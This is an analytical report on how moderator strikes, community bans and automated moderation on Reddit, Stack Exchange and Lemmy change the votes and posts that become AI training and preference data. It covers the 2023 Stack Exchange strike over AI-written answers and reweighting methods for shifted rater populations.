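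The same researchers also tested what happens when a model learns from people applying different standards. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained one model on each half and a third on both. They then showed each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

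| Ratings used for training | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, in equal parts | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |

The mix of standards clearly affected what the models preferred. This is stronger evidence than an invented example, but the standards were deliberately made to contrast, and they differed much more than those of veterans and other voters probably do. The rated responses also differed between the two halves of the data.

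Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. These ranges can be used to estimate *r*², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. Hidden context accounts for the rest. In one version, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings and 0.53 for both together. The lower combined value showed that the two sets of ratings conflicted, even though the model had no data on which standard each rater had used.

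A developer could apply such a model to votes from before and after an exodus, but would need to interpret the result carefully. If one side of a long-running disagreement left, *r*² could rise because the remaining voters agreed with each other more. The data would then look cleaner but represent fewer points of view.

### Restoring the old mix by reweighting

Survey researchers often face a similar problem, because the people who answer a survey rarely match the population they want to describe. The standard remedy is to give more weight to people from groups with too few respondents. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies this to the people who label training data:

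weight of a group = its share of the target population / its share of the raters

In the worked example, the target is the old half-and-half mix. After 45% of the veterans leave, the weights are

- veterans: 0.50/0.355 = 1.41
- others: 0.50/0.645 = 0.775, or a little over three quarters

The 275 remaining veterans then count as 387.5 people, and so do the 500 others. A's weighted share is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, as before. A developer can multiply each vote's contribution to the training loss by its weight. The PAIR method instead repeats examples in the dataset in proportion to their weights.

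Reweighting makes the result noisier because it relies more heavily on fewer people. If *w* is each person's weight and *n* the number of people, a common measure of what remains is

effective share of the sample = (Σ*w*)² / (*n* × Σ*w*²)

Here the effective share is about 92%, so the 775 remaining voters provide about as much information as 710 equally weighted ones. If 90% of the veterans left, each of the remaining 50 would need a weight of 5.5, and the effective share would fall to about 33%. If all of them left, weighting could not restore their votes.

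The correction also assumes that the veterans who stayed have the same tastes as those who left. Suppose the departing 45% picked A with probability 0.9. For all veterans to average 0.8, those who stayed must pick it with probability 0.72. Reweighting then raises A's share only to 0.56, not 0.60. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes more generally that weighting leaves differences within each group unchanged. It cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias, because those traits explained too little of how people voted. Length of membership might predict the preferences of a forum's voters just as poorly.

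For outsiders, though, the biggest obstacle is that public data do not show who voted. Stack Exchange provides more detail than Reddit's totals. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) lists the data its researchers had for each vote: the day, its place in the order of votes, the answer, and whether it was an upvote or downvote. The list does not include the voter's identity, so a developer cannot separate veterans' votes from other people's. X can adjust Community Notes ratings for viewpoint because it knows which contributor gave each one.

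Totals alone also cannot show why a preference changed. A's share would fall from 60% to about 54% if 45% of the veterans left. The same fall would occur if every veteran stayed but became less keen on careful answers, picking A with probability 0.68 instead of 0.8. Reweighting is appropriate only in the first case. Even if we knew who cast each vote, reweighting would not undo herding, because the departures would also have changed the early scores that the remaining voters saw.

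Some proposed methods need still more information about individuals. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that fits a separate reward model to each annotator and combines their preferences through a vote. The paper tests the system on simulated populations whose mix of values changes between periods, using 20 comparisons from each simulated person. The values were chosen by hand, so the test does not show how well the method would track a real community. A developer with only a thread's final scores could not fit any of these individual models.

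Someone must also decide which mix of raters is right. The half-and-half mix in the example is the forum's mix before the dispute, when veterans may already have had too much influence. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes a similar choice in a survey of AI users. Weighting the respondents to match all adults would have made the results less accurate, because AI users differ from other adults in age and education. For a baking assistant, the target might be experienced bakers, the forum's readers or everyone who might ask it a question. If the developer gave veterans a quarter of the weight, answers A and B would tie.

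## What happens when moderators stop work: Stack Exchange, 2019 to 2023

From June 5 to August 7, 2023, many of Stack Exchange's official moderators stopped work, other members stopped posting and voting, and the volunteers who ran the network's main spam detector switched it off. The strike disrupted more of the moderation system than the 2023 Reddit protest, during which bots kept removing posts.

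### How moderation works on Stack Exchange

Each part of the system affects the public record differently, and so affects the data dumps that developers download.

| Part of the system | How it works | What it keeps out of the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Readers report a post | Nothing, until someone acts on the report |
| Review queues | Members check lists of new posts, suggested edits and proposed closures | Edits they reject and posts they delete |
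| Closing | Moderators or several members stop new answers to a question | Answers that people would have written |
| Deletion | Moderators or several members take a post down | The whole post |
| Suspension | A moderator bars someone from posting for a time | Posts from that period, but not earlier ones |
| SmokeDetector | A bot finds likely spam and alerts volunteers | Much of the spam |

A moderator can also "destroy" an account, which deletes everything it posted. Stack Exchange describes this as a quick way to get rid of spam.

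Members with enough reputation share this work. Stack Overflow's *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018) points out that people who talk about the site's "mods" often mean these power users. Their share of the work varies greatly between sites. On the Mathematics site in 2022, moderators deleted 875 posts, while ordinary members and automated systems deleted 79,465, according to Stack Exchange's *2022* (2023). On Server Fault, a site for system administrators, moderators closed 3,550 questions in 2020 and everyone else closed 772, by Stack Exchange's count. A strike by moderators alone would hardly affect deletions on Mathematics, but Server Fault would lose about four fifths of its closures unless other members stepped in.

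Six spam flags automatically delete a post and hide its contents, according to Stack Overflow's *How does spam protection work on Stack Exchange* (2020), but on quiet sites it can take a while for enough people to notice an advertisement. A volunteer group called Charcoal built a bot, SmokeDetector, to speed this up. Charcoal says the bot scans about 100,000 new posts and edits a day and shares links to likely spam in chatrooms where volunteers are ready to flag it. In January 2017, the group also began casting up to three flags automatically when its systems were confident, according to Charcoal's *RFC from mods*. When the bot is off, every flag has to come from someone who happens to see the post.

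### The removal of Monica Cellio

The 2023 strike had its roots in a 2019 dispute. On September 27 of that year, the company removed Monica Cellio, who moderated six of the network's sites, without warning and for reasons other moderators found unclear. Several of them resigned in protest. George Stocker, a long-standing Stack Overflow moderator who left, wrote that the company had "forgotten how to lead" and no longer treated moderators as partners (Dice, 2019).

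*Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter*, an essay by a former employee, describes what followed. An employee told a reporter that Cellio had broken the code of conduct. The chief technology officer apologised on October 6, and in December the company and Cellio reached a legal agreement that essentially barred both from discussing it. Some moderators prepared to strike in February 2020 but never did. The former employee gives much of the credit to Teresa Dietrich, a new executive who announced steps towards reconciliation. Dietrich left in April 2023, about five weeks before the company told moderators to stop suspending people for AI-written posts.

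Nobody seems to have measured how the resignations affected the sites' content. A few months later, the pandemic changed how people used the sites, so the effect would be hard to isolate now.

### Why trust had already gone

Wu and colleagues studied why the 2023 dispute turned into a strike. They collected 15 posts, with their 194 answers and 1,876 comments, from Meta Stack Exchange, where members and staff discuss policy for the whole network. They also interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees between August 2024 and April 2025.

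Participants attributed the loss of loyalty described earlier to the Cellio affair, vague announcements and tools neglected for years, which all predated the AI dispute. A former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015.

One grievance was the company's proposal to remove the reputation requirement for voting. Members saw the requirement as a form of quality control. *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that an upvote requires 15 reputation points and a downvote 125, and that 55% of active users have enough points to upvote and 38% have enough to downvote. Dropping the requirement could have changed who rates posts even if no members left.

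The study probably overrepresents people who cared about the strike. The researchers recruited partly through a chat server that moderators had set up for it, and only 14 of the 195 people they contacted gave interviews. The interviews also took place more than a year after the events, when it was easy to see the Cellio affair as the beginning. But moderators had written open letters in 2019 and prepared a strike in 2020, so the distrust already existed then. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the strike as a power struggle between the platform's owner and its community.

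### The dispute over AI-written answers

In December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with it. They called the ban temporary because they felt they had no right to impose a permanent one, according to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026). The company supported them and let them suspend offenders for up to 30 days without warning. Its help page said that AI-written answers were so convincing that votes and members' other usual signals missed severe errors. If so, voting could not replace moderation. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study comparing Stack Overflow with Reddit, found that Stack Overflow users wrote their answers differently after the ban.

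On May 29, 2023, Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop suspending people for AI-generated content, in an instruction it later published in full (Stack Exchange, 2023). Moderators had to decline reports based on detection software or intuition. The only evidence they could accept was an author's own admission, though obvious leftover text, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. They could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor answers. The next day, the company published a shorter version in *What is the network policy regarding AI Generated content*, where it asked for "a very strict standard of evidence" without explaining what would meet it.

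#### The company's case

The company argued that nobody could reliably identify AI-written posts. In its first test, detection programs labelled 32% of posts from before ChatGPT's release as AI-written. It also found that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many ChatGPT suspensions as their share of activity would predict, compared with 0.6 times for users in the United States. The company blamed detectors that mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, but higher use of ChatGPT in some countries could also explain the difference.

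On June 7, Stack Exchange published more figures. Among people who posted at least three answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks had risen from about 0.4% to 6.6%. Yet the company estimated that AI-written answers on Stack Overflow had fallen from about 700 a week early in the year to between 70 and 100. If each suspended person had posted only three AI-written answers, the total would have been at least 330 a week. The company concluded that moderators were suspending many innocent people, and suspected that this was driving others away.

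#### The moderators' case

Moderators replied that detection software had never been their main evidence. Zoe, a Stack Overflow moderator, told the software news site DevClass that they combined patterns of user behaviour with other techniques. Others listed writing style, how often someone posted and the history of the account. They offered to take a blind test, but the company declined at the time.

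They also criticized the company's estimate that the site received 70 to 100 AI-written answers a week. The site saves a draft when someone pauses while typing, so pasted answers usually leave fewer drafts, and the company based its estimate on this pattern. If people learned to paste an answer and then edit it, the estimate would fall even if the number of AI-written answers did not. One user reported finding 14 obvious examples from a single account in an hour, about as many as the company thought the whole site received in a day.

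Stack Overflow's moderators could find only three cases in which staff had asked them about an appeal against a suspension for posting AI-generated content, and none had revealed a clear mistake. This is only weak evidence that the suspensions were correct, because company guidance told staff almost never to contact moderators about complaints. The negotiators learned of this guidance only during the strike.

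#### What the figures can settle

How much a detector's errors matter depends on which posts people check with it. At a fairly strict setting, one program wrongly flagged about 1 in 13 human-written answers. Suppose it also catches every AI-written one. Among 1,000 random answers from early 2023, when the company put the AI share at 2.5%, it would flag 25 AI-written answers and 75 human ones. If a moderator checked 1,000 answers that already looked suspicious, and half were AI-written, it would flag 500 AI-written answers and about 38 human ones. The company's objection is therefore decisive for random answers but much weaker for suspicious ones. However, the program may wrongly flag human answers more often when they look suspicious, which would make the second calculation too optimistic.

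The suspension figures are ambiguous too. Anyone who posted three answers in one week counted as a frequent answerer, even if they had just opened an account and pasted in all three. The company told DevClass that the extra suspensions were of people with "little or no prior content contributions". These accounts could have belonged to newcomers whom moderators wrongly suspended, or they could have existed only to post AI text.

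Neither side measured how often moderators were wrong. If they were often wrong, the ban had removed human writing, perhaps mostly by non-native English speakers, from the public record before the strike.

### The strike

Moderators began organising on June 1 and published their strike letter on June 5. By June 9, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including 127 of the network's 538 moderators, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). The company first said that 11% of moderators were on strike, and later said 22%. The share was much higher on Stack Overflow, the busiest site, where Zoe counted 15 of the 24 active moderators. The signatures do not show exactly how many moderators stopped work, because signers could keep working and others could stop without signing.

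Evidence of what happened next ranges from a public database to the strikers' own accounts.

| Effect | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer closed questions | A dip in the Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the sites' data, found by Scholtz and colleagues | Measured, though the cause is uncertain |
| A backlog of flags | A moderator's screenshot, reproduced in the same study | A record from one moment |
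| Spam staying up for half an hour or more in many cases | Mithical, a striking moderator, speaking to IT Brew | A participant's estimate |
| Review queues filling quickly on large sites | Wu and colleagues | Participants' accounts |
| Users withholding questions, answers and votes | The same study | Participants' accounts, with no count |
| More AI-written answers staying up | No public count | Inference from the instruction and the strike |

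The dip in closures is the best of this evidence, but fewer people asked questions that summer, which would also reduce closures. The share of new questions that members closed would be a better measure. Scholtz and colleagues do not claim that the strike caused the dip.

The half-hour estimate for spam has no comparable figure from before the strike. *Timeline for Massive Spam Attacks since couple of days* (2023) records that Server Fault users complained of "massive spam attacks" on June 13, and that one pointed out that SmokeDetector was probably not casting flags. Spam may have increased, or people may have seen more of the usual amount. Stack Exchange (2024) gives Server Fault's 2023 moderation totals only for the whole year, so they cannot show what changed during the strike. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that its own newer detection tool has halved the time spam stays up, so the network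 may now depend less on the volunteers' bot.

Smaller sites seem to have coped better. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could manage five days without moderation, while Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately. Even on Mathematics, a large site where nearly all moderators had joined the strike, one user wrote in July that they had noticed no sign of it outside the policy discussions. That is one person's impression, but it fits the small share of deletions that moderators made there.

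The best public data on AI-written answers come from before the strike. In reply to the company's June 7 figures, a member used the Data Explorer to show that deleted answers across the network jumped in December 2022. The number of surviving answers per new question stayed close to 0.74, in line with a gradual decline from about 0.8 in 2020. Moderators and members therefore seem to have deleted much of the first wave of AI-written answers. The data end too early to show whether more AI-written answers survived during the strike.

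### The August agreement

Three representatives from each side negotiated an agreement, which they announced on August 2. Moderators could again delete AI-written answers if they found one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. The company agreed to give moderators at least seven business days to review any binding network-wide policy. It also promised to keep its data dumps available, after a separate dispute over pausing them. Stack Exchange formally withdrew the May instruction, called it "obviously flawed", and apologised to moderators who felt it had accused them of racism.

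In a poll, moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike. The organisers ended it on August 7, and Charcoal decided to restart SmokeDetector. DevClass reported that moderation seemed to be back to normal. But some members still distrusted the company, and Wu and colleagues describe a few who left for Codidact, a similar site run by a non-profit.

The ban was still in force in July 2026. Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* warns that users who post AI-written text will probably lose both the text and any reputation it earned. Removing that reputation also protects the ratings, since reputation gives users the right to vote.

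### From one AI-written answer to a dataset

An invented example shows how an answer posted during the strike could enter training data:

1. On June 8, a new user pastes a ChatGPT answer into a Stack Overflow thread about a programming error. It is tidy and confident, but recommends a function that does not exist.
2. A reader flags it on June 9. The moderators who would normally check it are on strike, and two other readers upvote it because it looks right. This earns its author 20 reputation points, enough to start upvoting other people's posts.
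3. On June 12, someone posts a correct answer, which gets one upvote. A long-standing member who would have tested both answers has stopped voting.
4. A developer copies the site on June 20.
5. On August 9, a moderator works through the old flags and deletes the pasted answer.
6. The company publishes a new data dump in September, without that answer.

The June copy could have come from a web crawler or an official dump, since the company resumed its dumps during the strike, according to *June 5 strike who what when why and how to join*. The Stack Exchange rule of Askell and colleagues, described earlier, gives the pasted answer a score of 2 and the correct one a score of 1. The resulting preference pair trains a model to favour the answer with the function that does not exist.

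The June copy stays as it is. If the developer makes a new copy in September, its contents will depend on how members dealt with the answer.

| Action after the strike | Pasted answer in the September copy | Preference pair from the September copy |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator deletes it | Missing | None |
| A member corrects the code | Present, with working code | The corrected answer is still labelled as better |
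| Returning members vote it down to −3 | Present, with the error | The other answer is labelled as better |
| A moderator closes the question | Present, with the error | Same as in June |
| A moderator only suspends its author | Present, with the error | Same as in June |

As with the advertisement on the baking forum, downvotes leave a more useful preference pair than deletion does.

A developer could repair the June copy by comparing it with the September one and dropping every post that has disappeared. This would also drop answers that their authors deleted for personal reasons, and it would not change a model already trained on the June data. The June copy would also lack any human-written answer that a moderator wrongly deleted in April and restored in August. OpenAI has had continuous access to Stack Overflow's content since May 2024 under a partnership with the company, but continuous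 access fixes old copies only if the developer applies later deletions and edits to them.

The strike probably added few AI-written answers compared with the size of the whole archive. Even at 700 a week, the company's estimate for early 2023, nine weeks would add about 6,300, or roughly 0.01% of Stack Overflow's 58 million posts. The June estimate gives no more than 900. The true number could be higher if people posted more AI-written answers once they knew moderators had stopped enforcing the ban. The strike would matter most to a developer who trained only on recent answers, for example to teach a model about new software. In early 2023, 700 a week was about 2.5% of all new answers.

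## New moderators, automated moderation and changed norms

When the Stack Exchange strike ended in August 2023, the moderators could go back to their old roles. Reddit replaced some of the protesting teams that summer, so different people began deciding what stayed up. A new team can affect the data because it removes different posts and because members learn over time to write different ones.

### How members learn a norm

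A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how to behave. Members of a forum learn its norms from the posts they see, from votes and replies, and from having their own posts removed. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a study of opinions that people keep to themselves online, reviews earlier research and describes moderators setting a tone that other members imitate. It also cites a comparison of mental health discussions, in which people were more likely to post in moderated spaces and shared more vulnerable messages there. Moderation may therefore lead people to write more, as well as removing some of what they write, though people who are ready to open up may also prefer moderated spaces.

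r/NoSleep, a forum for horror stories, kept its norms through a large influx of newcomers. Its rules protect the illusion that the stories are real, so moderators removed even friendly comments praising the writing. Members interviewed for *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016) credited consistent enforcement, and one described how a moderator's interventions had taught her to take part properly. This is one forum that coped, and others with equally diligent moderators may have failed. In the Reddit communities with replaced teams, the situation was the other way round. Most members already knew the norms, and the newcomers were the people enforcing them.

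Enforcement also discourages some people from contributing. *Mind Your POV* (2018) cites research on Wikipedia in which editors, especially new ones, contributed less after others undid their changes, while the quality of contributions rose. A more lenient team might therefore get more writing, but of lower average quality.

Members might even prefer such a team. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that members of most kinds of subreddit, except news forums, talked more negatively about moderators who removed more content. Members talked more positively after a team added someone active in other communities. Neither result shows whether the moderators made good decisions. First impressions also may not last. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) found that members' views of how a community was run improved as soon as it added a rule,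 but the effect faded after six months.

### What r/AskHistorians would look like without its moderators

r/AskHistorians has a norm that deliberately works against votes. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, explains the reasoning as one of its moderators. A good historical answer takes time to write, but a reply posted early has longer to collect upvotes, and Reddit then shows it to more people. So the moderators remove jokes, bare links and short answers to leave room for an expert. They remove Holocaust denial for a similar reason, because a false answer would gain readers while someone was still writing the correction.

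Suppose that the moderators have stopped work, and someone asks whether medieval towns really punished bakers for selling underweight loaves. In this invented thread, four replies stay up:

| Reply | Posted after | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A joke about the baker's dozen | 10 minutes | 150 |
| A confident one-line answer, which is wrong | 25 minutes | 210 |
| A link to an encyclopedia | 40 minutes | 20 |
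| A long answer with sources | 9 hours | 80 |

If the moderators had been working, only the long answer would have remained, and the thread would have produced no preference pair. A dataset from the moderated forum contains pairs only from threads with at least two acceptable answers, so most of its pairs consist of two careful answers.

Without moderation, the four replies make six possible pairs. A developer who labels the higher score as better would rank the long answer above the link but below the joke and the wrong answer. If many threads looked like this and the developer drew one pair at random from each, the labels would be as follows:

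- One third would prefer a quick reply to the long answer.
- One sixth would prefer the long answer to a quick reply.
- Half would compare two quick replies.

The long answer wins only a third of its pairs. If we treat all quick replies alike, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score gap between the long answer and a quick reply is log((1/3)/(2/3)), or about −0.69, so the preference model would learn to score quick replies higher.

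The SHP dataset's timing rule, which requires the higher-scoring comment to be no older than the other, would prevent most of this by allowing only two of the six pairs. In one, the wrong answer scores higher than the joke. In the other, the long answer scores higher than the link, which is a useful example that the moderated forum would not have produced.

The timing rule, like any labelling rule, cannot help if people stop writing long answers. A historian who spends an evening on a reply and finds it ranked below a joke may not write another. Later threads would then contain only quick replies. The pretraining corpus would also lack the long answers, even though it doesn't depend on votes.

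AI-written answers make the moderators' job harder because someone can paste in a long one within minutes. Such an answer would collect the early votes, and even under the timing rule it could win a pair against any earlier joke it outscored. Gilbert cites an estimate that AI wrote only about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and partly credits moderators for the difference. The sites differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of what moderators achieve. Gilbert admits that the r/AskHistorians team sometimes bans real people by mistake, and that some people it wrongly flagged have withdrawn from the community.

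### Protest posts and replacement teams in 2023

Some moderators protested in 2023 by reopening their communities with absurd rules. For a time r/pics, one of Reddit's largest forums, accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Other teams labelled ordinary communities as adult, which stopped Reddit from selling advertisements in them. According to 9to5Mac's *Reddit moderators without expertise leading to dangerous advice, say ousted mods*, these included r/HomeKit and r/HomePod, which cover Apple's home devices.

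Both tactics could mislead a developer. Members upvoted pictures of Oliver to support the protest, so the scores from those weeks are a poor guide to what they normally liked. A filter that accepts any link above a minimum score would accept protest links along with useful ones. The adult label causes the opposite error, because a developer who excludes adult posts would also discard ordinary advice about speakers and thermostats. These distortions are fairly easy to fix, since a developer can leave out the affected weeks.

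The effects of replacing moderators are harder to date and could last much longer. According to TweakTown's *Reddit begins to clear house with the removal subreddit moderators*, r/malefashionadvice was one of the first communities where Reddit replaced the moderators, who had been urging members to move elsewhere.

9to5Mac summarises an Ars Technica investigation into whether the new teams knew enough about their subjects. The most serious examples came from r/canning, a forum about preserving food in jars, where a bad method can cause potentially fatal botulism. Dromio05, a removed moderator, pointed to two posts that stayed up under the new team. One linked to an article about "rebel canners" who use methods known to be unsafe, such as canning milk. The other was a recipe for a sauce made with canned tomatoes, for which no tested safe method exists.

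In r/ender3, a forum about a 3D printer, one new moderator had volunteered as a joke and had never touched such a printer. A former moderator, Deskparser, had enforced a rule that allowed display models of guns but not working guns. Deskparser said enforcing it needed attention every week because many users could not tell the two apart. In r/homeautomation, a warning about the dangers of household wiring no longer appeared on the newer version of the site.

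This evidence is thin because the complaints came mostly from people who had lost their positions, and nobody counted unsafe posts before and after the change. The "rebel canners" post was also labeled unsafe, so someone had noticed the problem. Still, votes are a poor substitute for expertise in canning. Botulism is rare, so most people who try an unsafe recipe will come to no harm and may upvote it. A developer who copies a post's text without its label would also lose the warning.

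No finished study seems to have measured toxicity or removals in the communities with new teams. Rajamani's planned comparison of support forums, described earlier, covers the blackout, not the replacement of moderators. Rajamani also cites an estimate that about 43% of moderators' work is invisible to outsiders, so public data would miss much of what a new team did differently. A useful study would compare communities that got new moderators with ones that protested for as long but kept their old team. It would also need the original text of removed posts to tell whether a drop in visible abuse came from better behavior or more removals.

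### What the 2020 ban shows about changed membership

Researchers have much better measurements of a different upheaval, Reddit's ban of about 2,000 communities on June 29, 2020, under a new rule against hateful content. Moderators of some of the largest subreddits had called for such a step. Reddit did not ban the communities' members, so researchers could follow what they wrote elsewhere on the site.

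*Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) followed people who had commented every month from December 2019 to March 2020 in the largest banned forums. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) included anyone who had commented in a banned forum at least once between January and March. Both studies compared the change in these users with the change in unaffected users over the same period, and left out comments made inside the banned forums.

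| | Cima and colleagues | Di Lizia and Shevchenko |
|---|---|---|
| Affected users | 16,540 regulars of 15 banned forums | About 189,000 users of 112 banned forums |
| Comparison group | Users of three large forums | Everyone else who commented on Reddit |
| Measure | Toxicity, as scored by a classifier | Slurs, counted from a word list |
| Users who left | 15.6%, against about 2% of the comparison group | No more than in the comparison group |
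| Change among the rest | Toxicity fell 4.1% | Slurs fell about 20% |

The two results on departures conflict less than they appear to. The 15.6% comes to 2,577 people. Even if all of them were in the Warwick sample, they would make up only 1.4% of it, which would hardly show against the normal turnover of Reddit users. The comparison group used by Cima and colleagues may also make the ban's effect look larger than it was. Its members wrote an average of about 1,090 comments outside their main forums in the seven months before the ban, while the affected users wrote about 500 outside theirs. People who comment that much rarely leave a site, whether or not there is a ban.

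The figures of 4.1% and 20% measure different things. A toxicity classifier responds to ordinary insults and swearing as well as hate, so someone who stops using slurs can still score as toxic. Slurs are also rare, so a large percentage fall in them may not change the average toxicity of someone's comments much. The estimated fall in toxicity also depends on the method. An earlier version of the first study, *The Great Ban* (2024), put it at 6.6%. The later version added the comparison group and used means instead of medians.

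The studies also report seemingly conflicting changes in how much people wrote, but they treat people who quit differently. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that the users most involved in the banned forums commented more elsewhere afterwards, 5% more according to their results section and 10% more according to their introduction. Data from Cima and colleagues show that affected users' total comments outside the banned forums fell by 32%, compared with 28% in the comparison group. Di Lizia and Shevchenko leave out weeks in which a person posted nothing, so someone who quit lowers Cima and colleagues' total but not Di Lizia and Shevchenko's average.

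Toxicity fell partly because the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who left averaged 0.167 before the ban and those who stayed averaged 0.147, for a combined average of 0.150. The departures therefore lowered the average by 0.003, and changes among those who stayed lowered it by another 0.006, to 0.141.

About 5% of the remaining users moved in the other direction, becoming more toxic by over 0.1 points. The researchers describe this as an increase of more than 70%, but that percentage is relative to the average user's toxicity, not to each person's own starting level. Most of these users did not post more or attract more replies, so their effect on the site was limited.

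#### Why a ban is only a partial guide

In the 2020 ban, Reddit closed communities with hateful norms, and their members moved to communities that still had moderators. In a moderator exodus, the community stays open but loses the people who enforced its norms. An exodus may also drive out the people who removed toxic posts, whereas the users driven out by the ban were more toxic than average. Neither study measured how the affected users voted, so neither shows how the ban affected preference data.

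After the ban, slur use kept falling for about ten weeks and then levelled off. Di Lizia and Shevchenko suggest that members had been carrying language from the banned forums into other discussions, and gradually stopped. They doubt that fear of punishment explains the fall, because Reddit had punished forums, not individuals. But people who had rarely used the banned forums cut back on slurs about as much as regulars did, which is odd if the cause was how much hateful language they had been reading. If members do carry language between forums, looser norms in one large subreddit could also spread to others through shared members.

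Reddit's earlier treatment of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, shows that the first effects of a change in moderation can reverse. Before banning the forum, Reddit quarantined it, which hid it from searches and made visitors opt in, and later restricted posting. According to *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022), toxicity inside the forum dropped immediately after the quarantine but had risen above its old level about six months later. After both measures, the news that members shared in other subreddits gradually became more polarised and less factual. A study that ended a few weeks after new moderators took over a subreddit could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

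### Rules Hub and the risk of a loop

Reddit is now automating more of this work. Rules Hub, which it began expanding in August 2026, uses a large language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. AutoModerator mostly looks for particular words and patterns. On the baking forum, it could block any post containing "discount code", but this would block a member's complaint about discount codes and miss a friendly recommendation planted by a shop. A language model can in principle tell the complaint from the planted recommendation.

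Moderators still write the rules. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, quotes Reddit as saying that they also choose which rules the system enforces and whether it sends a suspect post to them for review, filters it or removes it. Reddit says they can also read logs of the system's decisions. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, adds that they can test a rule on old posts before switching it on.

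Reddit tested the tool in more than 700 communities and has made it available to all new ones, but says it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The tool and two others should eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Reddit also hopes that communities will rely less on minimum karma and account age requirements, which would let more newcomers post.

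AutoModerator keeps applying its rules after the moderators who wrote them leave, though some of the rules are years out of date. Under Rules Hub, a departing team would leave only the wording of its rules. Reddit's model would interpret that wording, and an update to the model could change what counts as advertising without any moderator deciding to change it.

A larger problem could arise if Reddit used past removals to guide the model. Coverage of the launch does not mention this, but Reddit would have a reason to do it, since researchers have found that past decisions help a model apply a community's rules. The loop would work as follows:

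1. Moderators remove some posts and leave others up.
2. Reddit uses these decisions as examples for the model.
3. The model removes similar posts, and members stop writing them.
4. Most new removals are now the model's own, and they become examples for the next version.

Suppose the first version of an automated moderator is trained on the human moderators' decisions, and each later version is trained on the decisions of the version before it. If each version catches 90% of the violations that its source would have caught, and nobody corrects its misses, the first version catches 90% of the violations the moderators would have removed, the second 81% and the third 73%. Mistaken removals could also persist, because a post removed immediately gets no votes or replies to suggest that members valued it.

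The timing of an exodus would matter a lot in such a loop. If the training examples came from an experienced team, the community might keep roughly that team's standards after it left. If they came from the months after a replacement, every unsafe canning recipe that the new moderators missed would count as an example of an acceptable post. Moderators could limit the damage by regularly checking a random sample of posts, including ones the model had left up, and adding their corrections to the training examples.

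If an automated removal leaves the same "[removed]" placeholder as a human one, outsiders cannot tell the two apart in a public archive. A developer who trained a moderation classifier on those removals might then be teaching it to imitate Reddit's model while believing that the labels came from volunteers.

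## Where the leavers go and whether their writing reaches training data

People who leave Reddit or Stack Exchange in a dispute often keep writing somewhere else. Their votes no longer affect scores on the old site, but their posts elsewhere could still reach a training corpus if a developer copies the site that hosts them.

### Lemmy after the 2023 protest

Lemmy was one of the main destinations for people who left Reddit in 2023. It is free software for running forums much like Reddit's, with threads, upvotes and downvotes. Different people run it on hundreds of servers, which exchange posts, so a member of one server can reply to someone on another.

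Most Lemmy accounts are inactive. In autumn 2026, FediDB's live count, *Fediverse Software*, showed about 517,000 Lemmy accounts on 413 servers, but only 33,300 monthly active users. PieFed and Mbin, two smaller programs whose servers can exchange posts with Lemmy's, had another 6,400 monthly active users between them.

Early research was more hopeful. *User Sentiments and Dynamics in the Decentralized Web* (Nunes, 2023) found spikes in registrations as people arrived from Reddit and concluded that Lemmy had a promising future. The study drew on 48,272 comments, a survey of 354 people in major Lemmy communities and 16 interviews. But Nunes submitted the article on September 1, 2023, and a survey on Lemmy could not reach people who had already gone back to Reddit.

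Lemmy is too small to make much difference to a pretraining corpus. FediDB counted 4.09 million Lemmy posts, while *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports more than 27 billion posts and comments on Reddit. The Lemmy figure probably leaves out comments, but even with 20 comments per post, the total would be about 86 million, or 0.3% of Reddit's.

Preference data requires much less text. The SHP dataset has only 385,563 pairs, and Lemmy could match it if about one post in ten produced a usable pair. Many of those pairs would be based on only a few votes. But Lemmy's servers send each other every vote along with the account that cast it, so a server's operator can see who voted. A developer could use this record to separate veterans' votes from newcomers', which is impossible with Reddit's vote totals, though many voters would object.

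### Codidact and the members who stayed behind

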